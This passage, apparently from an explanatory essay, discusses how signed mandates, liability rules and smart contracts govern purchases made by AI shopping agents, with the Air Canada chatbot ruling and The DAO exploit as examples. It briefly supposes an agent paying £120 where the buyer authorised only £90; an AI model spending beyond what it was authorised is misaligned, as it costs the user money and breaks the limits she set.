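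In the launch version, the process depends on whether the user is present for the purchase. Suppose a woman asks her agent for running shoes. If she is present, the agent finds a pair, and the shop signs a record of the shoes, the price and the delivery terms. She then signs the same record, so each side can prove what the other agreed to. If she wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she signs her instructions beforehand, such as "these shoes in size 39, for no more than £90, before Friday." A further mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

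The shop can check that the signature is valid and that the purchase stays within the limits, but not whether the agent understood what she wanted. If she asked only for "good running shoes under £90" and the agent bought a pair that is useless on trails, she would be unhappy even if every signature was valid.

The protocol provides evidence about who is liable, but card-network rules, contracts and consumer law still determine who pays. If the agent pays £120, the mandate shows that the buyer never authorised it, which suggests that the agent's provider or whoever accepted the payment is liable. If the shop sends the wrong shoes, its signature is evidence against it. If the agent stays within badly worded instructions, the buyer may well bear the cost, unless she has a right to return the shoes.

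Most of this is contract law in machine-readable form. Signed orders, spending limits and letters of authority serve similar purposes on paper. Courts can also hold a company to its software's statements without any special protocol. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

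The new part is mostly speed and cost. Nobody would draw up a letter of authority for a £10 purchase, and no shop assistant would have time to check it. Software can write and check an equivalent mandate in a fraction of a second, even when the shop has never dealt with that agent before. The shop can learn whose agent it is from an identifier, but it needs the mandate to know what the agent may do that day.

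### Contracts that carry themselves out

A mandate leaves enforcement to banks and courts. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money, does some of the enforcing itself. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each lodge a deposit of D points, and the contract keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. Cooperating is then better against a cooperator if

30 > 37 − D, or D > 7,

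and better against a defector if

0 > 17 − D, or D > 17.

With a deposit of 10, each player will cooperate if they expect the other to, but they could still get stuck in mutual defection. With a deposit of 18, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other does. A person can make a deposit as easily as an AI agent can, and the only source code either needs to read is the contract's.

The contract has to be able to detect who defected. This is easy if two people are swapping digital tokens, because the contract can make both transfers or neither, so neither person can defect. But it can't detect whether a plumber has fixed a tap. Somebody has to report that, and both parties have to trust the report, much as they would have to trust an ordinary escrow agent to hold the money until the job is done.

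Software that enforces an agreement automatically also enforces its mistakes. In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in a smart contract called The DAO and drained ether worth tens of millions of dollars. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted a software change that undid the loss. This weakened the claim that nobody could interfere with the contract. A court can set aside a contract that one party signed by mistake, but the parties to a smart contract have to write such exceptions in advance.

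For a person dealing with an AI agent, these tools are mainly faster and cheaper versions of the signed order, the deposit and the escrow account. The ε program has no close human equivalent, because two people can't run each other's minds before deciding what to do. It may become useful when a tenant's agent deals with a landlord's agent, if each can safely run the other. The tenant would still need someone she trusts to confirm that the agent she was shown is the one that signed her lease.
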